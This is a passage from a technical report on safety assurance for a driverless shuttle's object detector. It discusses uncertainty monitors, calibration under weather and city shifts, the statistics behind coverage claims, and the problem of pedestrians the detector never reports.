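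*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) evaluated uncertainty estimates under dataset shift, and *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) cites it on why a detector in the real world has to recognise such changes. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) turned the problem into a test for detectors. A "self-aware" detector has to reject images it cannot handle, give calibrated scores in the images it accepts, and keep working under shift. In the driving version of the test, the detector trains on one collection of street images and is tested on 45,000 images from another collection, corrupted copies of those images, and 110,000 images that contain none of the objects it was trained to find.

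Oksuz and colleagues decide whether to reject an image by averaging the uncertainty (one minus the score) of its three most certain boxes. With the Faster R-CNN detector, this average was higher for an object-free image than for a street image in 97.3% of pairs. The summed uncertainty of all boxes was higher in only 27.1% of pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

The three-box average suits the shuttle less well than one might expect from the 97.3%. One clearly visible bus can give an image a low uncertainty even if the detector has missed the pedestrian beside it. An image of an empty street yields only weak boxes, so its uncertainty may be high when nothing is wrong. Misses were also the main problem in the new street images. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, which summarises these results, a version of Faster R-CNN missed 58.1% of the objects at its chosen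 threshold, while only 13.2% of the boxes it reported were wrong.

### What happens to calibrated detectors in bad weather

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measured how well detectors stay calibrated when sensor data deteriorate. They tested two 3D object detectors, one using six cameras and the other using lidar. They adjusted the scores for each class on 40% of a validation set and measured the calibration error on the other 60%. The error was 3.0% for the camera detector and 1.9% for the lidar detector. Under ten kinds of synthetic corruption at three levels of severity, the average error rose to 7.4% for the camera detector and 7.1% for the lidar detector.

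They then made the adjustment depend on how closely an object's internal features resembled those of correctly detected training objects. Under corruption, this reduced the camera detector's error only from 7.4% to 7.2%. These figures are averages over 30 combinations of corruption and severity, so the error in the worst of them was presumably higher.

A developer can at least take a rising calibration error as a warning. In the experiment by Mahin and colleagues, the error did not rise at night for three of the five detectors, all of which were trained on clear days.

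| Detector | Calibration error, clear day | Calibration error, night | People found, clear day | People found, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6% | 1.4% | 45% | 25% |
| YOLOv8m | 2.0% | 1.4% | 54% | 32% |
| YOLO11m | 2.1% | 1.4% | 55% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2% | 25.6% | 59% | 39% |
| DETR | 43.8% | 57.9% | 55% | 31% |

The three YOLO detectors were slightly better calibrated at night than by day, but they found far fewer people. The calibration error does not count the people a detector misses. It may also have stayed low because many boxes had very low confidence scores and nearly all of those boxes were wrong, as their scores implied.

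The clear and night images came from different collections, which could explain part of the drop but probably not most of it. The YOLO detectors performed about as well on fog images from the second collection as on clear images from the first.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* set a detector's score threshold so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects on clear days. At night, the detector missed between 28% and 36% at the same threshold. The paper also tested a separate model trained to estimate the probability that each box was real. This model's calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points on new images from the collection it had trained on. But in fog images from another collection, about 17% of the boxes it gave a probability near 9% were real. The model had become underconfident, and a system that relied on it would have discarded real objects.

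An assessor should not accept calibration on one dataset as evidence of calibration on another, and should ask for separate evidence of the monitor's coverage.

### Changes that can be sampled and changes that cannot

A developer can specify changes such as rain, darkness and a new city in the ODD and collect samples of them. For these changes, an assessor can accept a coverage figure, but only within the range tested. If the developer tested the monitor in rain of 4 to 10 mm per hour, the figure is not evidence of coverage at 15 mm per hour. The shuttle also needs a way to measure the rain while driving, so that it can detect when it has left the tested range.

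Changes of city are harder to sample than rain because each city counts as only one sample. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated their camera detector on Boston and tested it on Singapore. Unadjusted scores had an error of 10.1%. The ordinary adjustment reduced it to 5.1%, and the one based on internal features reduced it to 3.6%. These results are encouraging, but they come from one pair of cities. Even if a monitor met its target in ten randomly chosen cities, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would do so in at least 74% of similar cities, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. A shuttle with a fixed route avoids this problem because its developer can test it on that route.

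Nobody can deliberately collect examples of a change they haven't foreseen. Tests can use withheld conditions instead, but results for one kind of novelty may not carry over to another. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) tested three monitors on image classifiers trained on small everyday photographs. One combination of monitor and classifier ranked pictures of house numbers as more unusual than ordinary photographs in 88% of pairs. With random noise in place of the house numbers, the figure fell to 5.5%, meaning that the combination ranked the noise as more familiar than the photograph in almost every pair.

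For unforeseen changes, therefore, the assessor should use a coverage of zero in the risk calculation. The developer may still have good reason to keep the monitor switched on, because safety engineers use two criteria for acceptable risk. A fixed target, such as a maximum number of harmful events per hour, requires a figure with a stated confidence. The ALARP criterion requires the developer to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" by adopting every measure whose benefit justifies its cost.

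A monitor built for rain costs little to run in other conditions and might catch a problem nobody foresaw, so ALARP is a reason to run it everywhere, as long as its false alarms do not add more risk than it is likely to remove. But doing everything practicable does not prove that the result is safe enough. The shuttle still has to meet its fixed target without relying on the monitor in unforeseen conditions.

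### How many failures a coverage claim needs

The earlier requirement of 29 hazardous misses for a coverage of 0.9 comes from a general formula. If none of *n* independent failures is silent, meaning without a timely alarm, the data support a coverage of at least *c* with 95% confidence when

*c*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *c*

A monitor with true coverage below *c* would then have had less than a 5% chance of flagging all *n*. The table gives the numbers required. Its last column assumes the detector fails dangerously once in 1,000 encounters.

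| Coverage claimed | Failures needed if none is silent | Failures needed if one is silent | Labelled encounters needed if none is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 46 | about 29,000 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | about 299,000 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 | about 2,995,000 |

These numbers apply to each condition separately, so a developer who claims 0.99 for rain, for darkness and for the two together needs nearly 900,000 encounters. People or a reliable reference sensor must check every encounter, including those that the monitor did not flag. If labellers review only the flagged images, they will find no silent failures and the coverage will appear to be 100%.

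At the earlier rate of one hazardous miss per 1,000 hours of heavy rain, ten shuttles that each drive 300 hours a year in heavy rain would take about a century to produce 299 hazardous misses. Most of the misses will therefore come from staged tests or simulation, where the mix of causes may differ from the mix on the road.

Suppose the monitor flags 98% of the misses caused by a smeared image and 60% of those caused by dark clothing. If smeared images account for 80% of the staged failures, the measured coverage is 90%. If they account for 40% of the failures on the route, the coverage there is 75%. The developer can avoid guessing the mix by claiming coverage separately for each cause, or by claiming the lowest figure for all causes.

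Testing many conditions also makes lucky passes more likely. If a monitor's coverage is just under 0.9 in each of the 60 combinations of weather, light and traffic mentioned earlier, and the developer tests 29 failures in each, about three combinations will pass by chance. A confidence level of 99.9% would make even one lucky pass unlikely, but it requires 66 failures per combination.

### Why video frames are not independent failures

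Counting frames can make too few failures look like enough evidence. If a shuttle camera takes ten images a second and the detector misses a pedestrian for three seconds, the camera records 30 images of that failure. Ten such encounters provide 300 images, which looks like enough for a claim of 0.99.

The 300 images contain hardly more information than the ten encounters. Successive frames show the same person in the same coat through the same wet lens, so if the monitor flags one of them it will probably flag the next. Statisticians estimate the effective number of observations as

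*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of frames per encounter and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same encounter. With *n* = 300, *m* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.9, the effective number is about 11. Ten independent failures, all flagged, support a coverage of only 0.74 with 95% confidence.

Counting encounters may still overstate the evidence. If all ten took place on one evening with the same test dummy and the same film of water on the lens, those shared conditions could make every one easy to flag. An assessor should ask how many separate evenings, places, people and lenses the data include.

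Near-identical frames can also make a monitor look better than it is in a test. If a developer divides a video's frames at random, almost every test frame has a close copy in the data used to set the alarm threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* keeps groups of near-duplicate frames together when it divides its data. For the shuttle, keeping whole days together would be safer.

### Real, synthetic and borrowed test data

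The most direct support for a coverage claim is real data from the condition in question that the developer has kept out of training and tuning. The main danger is repeated use, because a developer who tests the monitor, moves the alarm threshold and tests again on the same failures is tuning on them. One remedy is to give the data to the assessor, who runs the final test once.

Synthetic corruption makes it easy to vary one condition at a time. The developer can add rain to a dry image in ten steps and keep the original labels, then check that the uncertainty estimate rises before the detector misses the pedestrian. This supports a claim that the monitor responds to a particular kind of degradation. It can't establish coverage in real rain, which also makes the road reflective and leads people to put up hoods and umbrellas, and a hundred altered versions of one image still count as only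 one encounter.

A monitor trained on simulated rain may learn to recognise the software that generated it. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk by training their monitor on one set of image degradations and testing it on another, as well as on natural weather. The shuttle's developer could also collect a modest number of real failures in rain. If the monitor flags 95% of the synthetic failures but only 20 of 29 real ones, the assessor should disregard the synthetic figure. If it flags all 29, the assessor has reason to trust the simulation for intermediate rain intensities, but little reason to trust it for hail.

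Data from unfamiliar places show whether the monitor depends on local details such as road markings or the colour of buses. Public datasets are convenient for this because they are already labelled, but their cameras may differ from the system's own in lens, height and exposure, so a poor result could be due to the camera rather than the city. A good result is more useful because it shows that the monitor worked despite several changes at once.

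### Testing the monitor on errors

Many studies test monitors by mixing familiar images with images from another dataset and scoring how well the monitor separates the two. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues (2023) argue that a monitor should instead be tested on how well it detects the model's errors, whether or not anyone has labelled the inputs as novel.

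The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images come from a new city, and a monitor flags exactly those 200, so it detects novelty perfectly. Suppose also that the object detector makes 20 hazardous errors, five in the new city and 15 on familiar streets. The monitor flags only five of the 20 errors, a coverage of 25%, and raises 195 false alarms on images that the detector handled well.

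Henriksson and colleagues used the kind of scoring that Guérin and colleagues reject. Henriksson's team counted a false alarm whenever a monitor rejected a familiar photograph, even if the classifier had got it wrong. The shuttle's developer might want the monitor to reject those misclassified photographs. A high score for separating datasets is therefore not evidence of coverage, although a developer can use it to choose which monitors to test properly.

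In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) also judges runtime measures by the hazardous errors they catch, separately for each class of error. He warns that there may be no effective runtime measure for some classes, such as missed objects.

### Checks on the whole scene

SafeML measures the statistical distance between recent inputs and the training data. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) shows how to turn this distance into a score that indicates whether a system is still within its intended scope. The team blurred images of German traffic signs and added fog to them, formed 1,500 batches of 50 images, and fitted a curve that predicts a classifier's error rate from the distance. Ordinary sign images scored between 0 and 0.11, and images of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1.00.

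The team repeated the exercise for a person detector. Batches of everyday photographs scored between 0.01 and 0.15, while batches of Cityscapes street scenes scored between 0.43 and 0.47. The method clearly distinguishes the two sets of images. However, the demonstration includes no count of the detector's errors on Cityscapes, so a score of 0.44 there is an extrapolation from blur and fog to something quite different, and the detector may still find people in those scenes perfectly well.

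A distance check like this could support a claim that the shuttle can detect when it has left its tested conditions. But the check needs a batch of images. At ten images a second, a batch of 50 takes five seconds, and at 30 km/h the shuttle covers 42 metres in that time. A single pedestrian in a dark coat would also barely change the batch's statistics. The check is useful for deciding whether to continue the service in worsening weather, but it comes too late to protect a particular person.

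Becker and colleagues compare each image with clean ones instead. They attach a small network to the detector's internal features and train it to group images by type of degradation, whatever the images show. An image's distance from the clean group then measures how degraded it is. This works even when the detector reports nothing, which leaves a monitor based on box scores with little information. They also explain that a general novelty check may work poorly because it can flag a clean image of an unfamiliar scene and miss a degraded image of a familiar one.

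Becker and colleagues' method supports a claim about image quality. They state that they are not trying to predict individual errors, and they mainly measure how well the monitor separates clean images from degraded ones. For the shuttle, the developer would still have to show that hazardous misses happen mainly in images with a high degradation score. An exception could be failing to detect a person in dark clothing in a dark but sharp image. The developer would also have to recheck the alarm threshold after changing the camera.

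### Error bounds and conformal guarantees

An uncertainty wrapper is a second estimator around a model that it treats as a black box. Kläs and Sembach proposed it in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019). The wrapper divides the intended scope into parts by factors such as rain and lighting. For each part, it uses separate test data to calculate an upper bound on the model's error rate at a chosen confidence level. It also estimates whether the current input is within the scope.

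For example, the developer might have 1,000 independent images taken in light rain and daylight, with no hazardous error in any of them. The wrapper can give an error rate of at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, or at most 0.9% with 99.99% confidence. An assessor can check this arithmetic, which is a considerable advantage over a number from a network. If "error" includes missed pedestrians, the bound covers them too.

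However, every image in light rain and daylight gets the same 0.3%. The wrapper can make the shuttle drive more slowly in some conditions, but it cannot identify individual images in which the detector has missed someone. The bound is also an average over all conditions that the wrapper's factors leave out. If lens dirt is not one of the factors and lenses are dirtier in service than in the test data, the true error rate can exceed the bound while the wrapper still reports that the shuttle is within scope.

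Developers can also use conformal methods, which appeared earlier in a robot planner, to set an alarm threshold. In the simplest case, the developer collects nine hazardous failures and sets the threshold at the strictest level at which the monitor still flags all nine. The chance that the monitor misses the next failure is then at most one in ten. This bound relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the ten failures were equally likely to occur in any order, so the new one is no more likely than the others to be the hardest to flag.

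The conformal result needs only nine failures, compared with the 29 required earlier, because its coverage figure is an average over all the sets of nine that the developer might have collected. For a given set, there is up to a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that the resulting threshold gives coverage below 0.9. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the installed threshold gives coverage of at least 0.9 still needs 29 failures.

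Changing weather breaks the exchangeability assumption. Rain lasts for minutes or hours, so the images from one trip are not random draws from a year of driving. The theoretical correction for this shift depends on the distance between the test data and the road data, which nobody knows. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* therefore calibrates its threshold separately for each condition. With a limit of 20% on missed objects, the separate thresholds kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4% in fog, rain, sand and snow, whereas a single threshold for all weather led to 25.1% misses in fog.

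The separate thresholds also restored the limit at night, but with 43 to 117 false detections per image. A shuttle that braked for each one could not operate. The vehicle must also determine which threshold applies, and the camera-only methods of weather recognition tested in the paper could not distinguish fog from other conditions. The shuttle could use a rain sensor or a weather service instead, but the safety case would then need an argument for that source too.

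### Monitors for the assumptions of the argument

In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitoring the assumptions on which a safety argument rests. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its designers can prove the mission safe if, among other things, the vehicle responds to commands as their model predicts, its distance estimates have bounded errors, and the detector misses no obstacle. A separate monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it currently holds.

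The assumptions that matter depend on the situation. If the detector has reported an obstacle, whether it misses obstacles is irrelevant for the moment, and the error in the estimated distance becomes important. The paper's text explains this clearly, but its formula swaps the assumptions about missed and false obstacles. The combined result is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is on track, because a violated assumption does not always lead to harm.

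A cautious way to combine the assumptions is to add up their probabilities of being violated. If three assumptions each hold with probability 0.95, all three hold with probability at least 0.85, however they are related. Multiplying the probabilities would wrongly treat the assumptions as independent, when murky water can violate several at once.

The idea fits safety cases well because it links each runtime signal to a stated claim, but it is still weak evidence. Ruchkin and colleagues' position paper reports no test results, and the bound is valid only if the designers have listed every relevant assumption and calibrated every monitor. For perception, they plan to use calibrated confidence from the neural network, which can lose its calibration when conditions change. On the shuttle, the monitor for "the detector has missed nobody" would need the same labelled misses as any other coverage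 claim.

### Evidence from operation

Data from the shuttle's own service come from the right route, camera and weather, which no test set can match. But the fleet records only about three hazardous misses a year in heavy rain, so the developer will almost certainly have retrained the detector before the fleet has recorded 29 of them.

A few failures are enough to cast doubt on a claim, however. If the monitor really flags 90% of hazardous misses, the chance that it stays silent on at least two of the first three is only 2.8%. Two silent misses in the first year would be a good reason to withdraw the credit until the developer can explain them. SPIs provide much better grounds for revoking a coverage claim than for establishing one, so the safety case should rely on other evidence at launch and state in advance which field results would invalidate it.

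Even if the operator checks the camera against another sensor after each trip, the count will omit a pedestrian whom both sensors missed unless something else, such as a complaint or a collision, draws attention to the event.

### Conditions for accepting a coverage claim

An assessor could reasonably give an uncertainty monitor credit under changed conditions if the developer meets the following requirements. They are a synthesis of the evidence and arguments above and do not come from a standard or other published rule.

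- The claim names the condition in measurable terms, along with the detector version, the kinds of hazardous failure it covers and the latest moment at which an alarm still counts.
- The developer measured coverage on the detector's hazardous failures, including missed objects, in data that played no part in training or in setting the alarm threshold.
- The risk calculation uses the lower confidence limit for coverage, based on independent encounters.
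- Synthetic or staged failures count only for causes on which the developer has compared them with real failures.
- The vehicle can recognise when it has left the tested conditions, by means that do not depend on the same uncertainty estimate, and it then stops relying on the monitor.
- Coverage in unforeseen conditions enters the risk calculation as zero.
- The developer and the assessor agree before launch how many silent misses in service will cancel the credit.

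## Objects the detector never proposes

A monitor that checks the scores of reported boxes cannot flag a pedestrian that the shuttle's detector misses completely, because there is no box for that pedestrian. This is true however well the monitor covers other failures. The network may still have calculated a score for the pedestrian and then discarded it, depending on the type of detector and the step at which the pedestrian was missed.

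### Where a pedestrian drops out

Faster R-CNN works in two stages. It covers the image with a dense grid of template boxes, called anchors, and a small network gives each anchor an "objectness" score for whether it contains any object. This network also adjusts the anchors to fit the objects and keeps those with the highest objectness, typically 1,000, as proposals. A second network then scores each proposal for every class and for "background".

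The first stage can miss a pedestrian because no adjusted anchor fits them, or because the anchors that fit have low objectness. Either way, the second stage receives no well-placed candidate. In the second stage, "background" may score highest, or "pedestrian" may score highest but still fall below the threshold. Duplicate removal can then delete a correct box because it overlaps a badly placed one with a higher score, such as one stretched over two people standing together.

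RetinaNet, a dense one-stage detector, skips the first filter and classifies every anchor. In a 640 by 480 pixel image it has 163,206 candidates, compared with 1,000 for Faster R-CNN. It therefore rarely lacks a candidate for an object, but its classifier has to reject far more background.

In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) identified the step at which these two detectors lost each object they missed in COCO's everyday photographs. They counted a candidate as well placed if its IoU with the object was at least 0.5, and used a score threshold of 0.3. The table gives each step's share of the misses.

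| How the detector lost the object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | Score left inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No well-placed candidate | 20.0% | 5.9% | No class score, at most a low objectness score |
| Adjustment moved the box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% | A class score for a misplaced box |
| No class scored above 0.3 | 58.2% | 77.9% | A low class score |
| Only a wrong class scored above 0.3 | 12.2% | 9.5% | A score under the wrong class |
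| Duplicate removal deleted the correct box | 7.1% | 6.6% | A class score above the threshold |

Miller and colleagues do not separate candidates that look like background from those that fall just short of the threshold, so the row for low class scores includes both.

A well-placed box with a class score therefore existed for 77.5% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94% of RetinaNet's. A monitor could in principle recover those scores. For one in five of Faster R-CNN's misses, the second stage had no well-placed box to score, so lowering its threshold would not have helped. (A worse-fitting candidate, with an IoU of 0.4 for instance, may still have existed, and that could be enough to slow a shuttle.)

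The share of misses from each cause depends on the images. In pictures from robots exploring underground, low class scores caused 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. In photographs taken in poor light, the lack of a candidate caused only 7% of Faster R-CNN's misses and none of RetinaNet's. The shuttle's developer would have to repeat the analysis on images of rainy streets.

The detection transformer (DETR) and its variants replace anchors with a fixed set of several hundred "queries", each of which outputs one box and a probability for every class and for "no object". Training pairs each real object with one query and penalises the unpaired queries for reporting an object. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) shows that this produces one calibrated score per object. The remaining queries get scores near zero, even when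 their boxes fit an object well.

A transformer misses a pedestrian if no query's box covers them, or if every box that does cover them scores too low. Duplicates rarely need a separate removal step, because training has already pushed their scores down. This makes low scores hard to interpret. A well-fitting box with a score of 0.02 may duplicate one the detector has already reported, or it may be the only sign of a pedestrian it has missed. Checking whether a reported box covers the same spot would settle some cases. Miller and colleagues did not trace misses in transformers, so comparable shares are not available.

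### A calibration error of zero with 50 missed pedestrians

Suppose a detector reports 1,000 boxes, all with a score of 0.95, and 950 of them are correct. The test images contain 1,000 pedestrians, and the detector reports no box for 50 of them. The score matches the share of correct boxes exactly, so the calibration error is zero, yet 5% of the pedestrians have no score.

The 50 wrong boxes might be on lamp posts or reflections, and flagging them would mostly prevent unnecessary braking. A monitor that flagged all 50 would catch every error in the detector's list but none of the missed pedestrians.

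If half of the hazardous failures are complete misses and the monitor flags 90% of the others, its coverage is 0.45. With the other values from the earlier worked example, the monitor then reduces the risk by a factor of 1.5 instead of 4.1.

Running several networks, or one network several times, doesn't solve the problem of missed objects. The software groups overlapping boxes from the different passes and averages their scores. If no pass produces a box for a pedestrian, there is no group to average, and the disagreement between passes is zero, as it would be for an empty road.

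Some misses vary from pass to pass. Of the 50 missed pedestrians, 30 might appear in a few of 20 passes, and the software could recover them if it kept groups of so few detections. The other 20 might appear in none. The passes share an image and most of their weights, so a person in a dark coat against a dark wall is hard to find in every pass. If each pass instead had an independent 50% chance of missing someone, all 20 would miss that person only about once in a million times.

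*Probabilistic Object Detection* (Hall, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) tested the SSD detector on 5,000 images containing 36,781 objects. At a score threshold of 0.5, the ordinary version missed 27,782 objects. A version that ran 20 passes per image, with random parts of the network switched off each time, missed 26,271. The repetition may not account for all of this 5% reduction, because the second version also had extra layers. SSD is an old detector with a very high miss rate, but the reason repetition helped so little also applies to newer detectors.

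### Measures that count misses

Recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, is the simplest measure that counts misses. The miss rate is one minus recall. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, the 2019 voting draft of UL 4600 required at least the false-negative rate (misses) and the false-positive rate (false detections) as support for a claim about perception performance.

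Hall and colleagues propose a combined measure, the probability-based detection quality (PDQ). For each detection matched to an object, it takes the probability given to the correct class and a score for how well the box covers the object, and calculates their geometric mean, *q*. Then

PDQ = (sum of all *q*) / (matched detections + missed objects + false detections)

A missed object adds nothing to the sum but increases the denominator, so it lowers the result.

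Park and colleagues instead calculate an error for every real object. In their object-level calibration error, a pedestrian given a score of 0.95 for the right class contributes (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025, and a missed pedestrian contributes 1. The table applies these measures to the 1,000 boxes, assuming that the correct ones fit perfectly. In the last column, the same boxes come from streets with 2,000 pedestrians, of whom the detector missed 1,050.

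| Measure | 50 of 1,000 missed | 1,050 of 2,000 missed |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error over reported boxes | 0 | 0 |
| Share of reported boxes that are correct | 95% | 95% |
| Recall | 95% | 47.5% |
| PDQ (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Object-level calibration error (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.53 |

A developer who chooses a score threshold by minimizing the ordinary calibration error can cause the detector to miss objects. Park and colleagues varied the threshold from 0 to 1 and found that this error was lowest close to 1, where the detector discards almost every box. Their object-level error was lowest at about 0.3 for one transformer and 0.5 for another.

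Neither combined measure can replace the miss rate in a safety case. PDQ gives a missed pedestrian the same weight as a false detection, and it can be low just because boxes fit badly. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) adds that PDQ works only for 2D image boxes and has no straightforward extension to 3D. In the object-level error, a pedestrian reported as a car with complete certainty contributes 2, twice as much as a missed pedestrian, although the shuttle would brake for a car. This measure also leaves out false detections that overlap no real object.

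### Does silence already contain a score?

An engineer might object that a dense detector does score the whole image. RetinaNet calculates a pedestrian score for each of its 163,206 anchors, so when it reports nothing at some spot, it has given every anchor there a low score. The missing detection would then be an implicit prediction of "no object", with a score that a monitor could use.

The objection is right that most missed objects have a score somewhere in the network. In Hall and colleagues' test, lowering the threshold of one version of Faster R-CNN from 0.5 to 0.05 reduced the misses from 12,258 to 6,859, which was still 19% of the objects. But it also raised false detections from 20,444 to 130,009, about 20 more for each object recovered. A shuttle that slowed down for all of them would make very little progress.

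The shuttle's planning software needs the probability that a whole region, such as the next 20 metres of its lane, is free. A low pedestrian score also does not provide this probability, and Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, point out that ordinary detectors do not output it. They built a substitute from the detectors' objectness scores by multiplying the "no object" values across a region. For random regions of 1,000 pixels in street images, the substitute's calibration error was 0.9915 out of a possible 1, with both Faster R-CNN and another detector, CenterNet.

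The multiplication fails because it treats neighbouring pixels as independent. If each pixel has a 99.9% chance of being empty, the product is 37% for 1,000 pixels and 14% for 2,000, although the larger region may be just as clear. An error of 0.99 means the product was close to zero almost everywhere, although about 99% of the regions were empty.

Riedlinger and colleagues reduced the calibration error to 0.0023 by rescaling the formula's result, but the improvement disappeared when they changed the size of the regions. Even at the original size, the low error is weak evidence, because a rule that gave every region a 99% chance of being free would be almost as well calibrated and could not locate any pedestrians.

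Missing labels also distort the background score, because everything without a label counts as background during training. Suppose annotators overlooked six in ten people in dark rain capes. A detector that learned those labels perfectly would give such a person a pedestrian score of 0.4, which is below a threshold of 0.5. If the annotators of the test images overlooked the same kind of people, the score would appear calibrated.

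In transformers, the training rule itself changes the score. For a query with probability *P* of being paired with a real object, Park and colleagues derive the object score that minimises the training loss:

*p* = *P* / (*P* + *w*(1 − *P*))

Here *w* is the weight on the background class, for example 0.1. With that weight, a query with a 10% chance of being paired with an object should get an object score of 0.53 and a "no object" score of 0.47, although "no object" is the correct output for that query 90% of the time.

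The detector normally discards low-scoring detections before it sends anything to the planning software. Hoss (2023) notes in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* that a list of objects represents absence only implicitly. Testers therefore cannot count "true negatives", cases where the detector was right to report nothing.

A developer could keep the low scores and build a monitor on them. Miller and colleagues suggest looking for places where the first stage of Faster R-CNN found high objectness but the detector reported no box. They note that the first stage had proposed the object in every miss they attribute to the background, which is true by definition because they would otherwise have attributed the miss to the first stage. Most of the 1,000 proposals in a typical image contain no missed object, so the developer would still have to show that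 such a monitor can pick out the few that do.

### Known, unknown and hidden objects

The pedestrian in these examples is visible and belongs to a class in the training data, but a shopping trolley rolling into the road may not belong to any class. If the detector has no class for trolleys, reporting nothing can be correct by the standard of its training data. If the test set has no labels for trolleys either, missing them doesn't lower the measured recall, so the detector could have a recall of 100% and overlook every trolley.

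Open-set object detection also tries to find such objects. Zheng, Li and colleagues write in *Towards Open-Set Object Detection and Discovery* (2022) that these detectors put everything unfamiliar into a single category, "unknown". That would be enough for the shuttle, which has to avoid the trolley but doesn't need to name it. Dhamija and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection: Open Set* (2020), which is cited in *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023).

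Repeated passes may not help with unknown objects either. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) reports that Dhamija and colleagues found worse open-set performance when they added random dropout passes to Faster R-CNN. The paper also distinguishes objects that appeared unlabelled in the training images from those that never appeared. If trolleys stood unlabelled on the pavement in the training images, the detector has learned to treat them as background. Its response to an object it has never seen, such as a fallen wind-turbine blade, is harder to predict. A developer should therefore test both kinds, because a good result for one is weak evidence about the other.

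A child behind a parked van is a third case. The camera records no part of the child, so no score, threshold or ensemble can help. The planning software has to choose a speed that leaves room to stop if someone steps out. The safety case needs a separate claim for this and should not cite the uncertainty monitor as evidence for it.

### What counts as a miss

The miss rate and the monitor coverage depend on what testers count as a miss. Hoss's checklist covers the choices that testers should state, and this invented example shows how much a few of them matter. In a rainy test log with 1,000 labelled pedestrians, the detector fails to match 70 of them in at least one frame. Each row adds a rule to those above it.

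| Rule | Pedestrians counted | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every labelled pedestrian | 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% |
| Ignore anyone more than 50 metres away | 800 | 40 | 5.0% |
| Ignore anyone more than half hidden | 750 | 25 | 3.3% |
| Accept any box within two metres as a match | 750 | 12 | 1.6% |
| Ignore gaps of a single frame | 750 | 6 | 0.8% |

The developer could report a miss rate of 7% or 0.8% for the same detector, depending on which rules are applied. The choice also changes the monitor's measured coverage. If the monitor flags 20 of the 70 misses counted under the first rule, including five of the six that remain under all five rules, its coverage is 29% by the first count and 83% by the second.

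Each rule is defensible, but some could hide a dangerous failure. Hoss warns that a pedestrian outside the tested area may be running towards the road. A half-hidden person may be about to step out from behind a van. Accepting a box two metres from the pedestrian's true position is too lenient for the shuttle, which needs about 19 metres to react and slow down. If a pedestrian at 18 metres appeared to be at 20, the shuttle would seem to have enough room but would be a metre short. Ignoring a single missed frame is easier to justify, because the shuttle can still brake in time.

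The reference data can also hide misses. If annotators label the shuttle's own camera images, they cannot label a person hidden by rain, so the test records no miss. Finding such people requires a better view, for example from lidar or a drone. The nuScenes tracking benchmark, one of Hoss's examples, includes an object only if at least one lidar or radar point falls on it, and it ignores objects beyond 40 to 50 metres, depending on their class.

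Computing time also delays detection. Many tests match the detector's output to when the camera took the image, which leaves out this delay. If the detector needs 0.3 seconds, the shuttle travels another 2.5 metres at 30 km/h before the pedestrian appears in the list. A test that counts detections only once they are available would treat those first frames as misses.

In an earlier version of the checklist, *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, Hoss (2023) argues that a miss cannot be defined objectively, mainly because labelling involves judgement and nobody can fully specify what every road user looks like. Hoss concludes that miss statistics can support a safety argument only if the testers have defined a miss clearly. Even a detector with no misses could be unsafe, for instance if it misjudged a cyclist's speed.

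### Recent miss rates

Published miss rates vary widely, largely because of these choices. One of the highest comes from *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (August 2026), which describes a way to select the riskiest frames from a driving dataset for a safety audit. In the frames it selected from the ZOD dataset, the detector missed 87.3% of the pedestrians. Because the method selects for risk, the miss rate in ordinary traffic should be much lower.

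The five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested missed roughly half of the people even in ordinary clear-day images, and more at night. However, those results include people at every distance, many of whom the shuttle could not have hit.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) criticises the usual practice of comparing detectors on a "reasonable" subset of the CityPersons street images. It argues for new measures that focus on pedestrians close to the vehicle, such as one standing directly in front of it. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) groups pedestrians by pose and by how much of the person is hidden, then calculates a separate miss rate for each group at each of four score thresholds.

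The shuttle's developer could combine the two approaches and report the miss rate for people within 20 metres in heavy rain, with separate figures for those who are standing, sitting or partly hidden. None of the published figures above can replace that measurement.

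## Ways to signal that an object may have been missed

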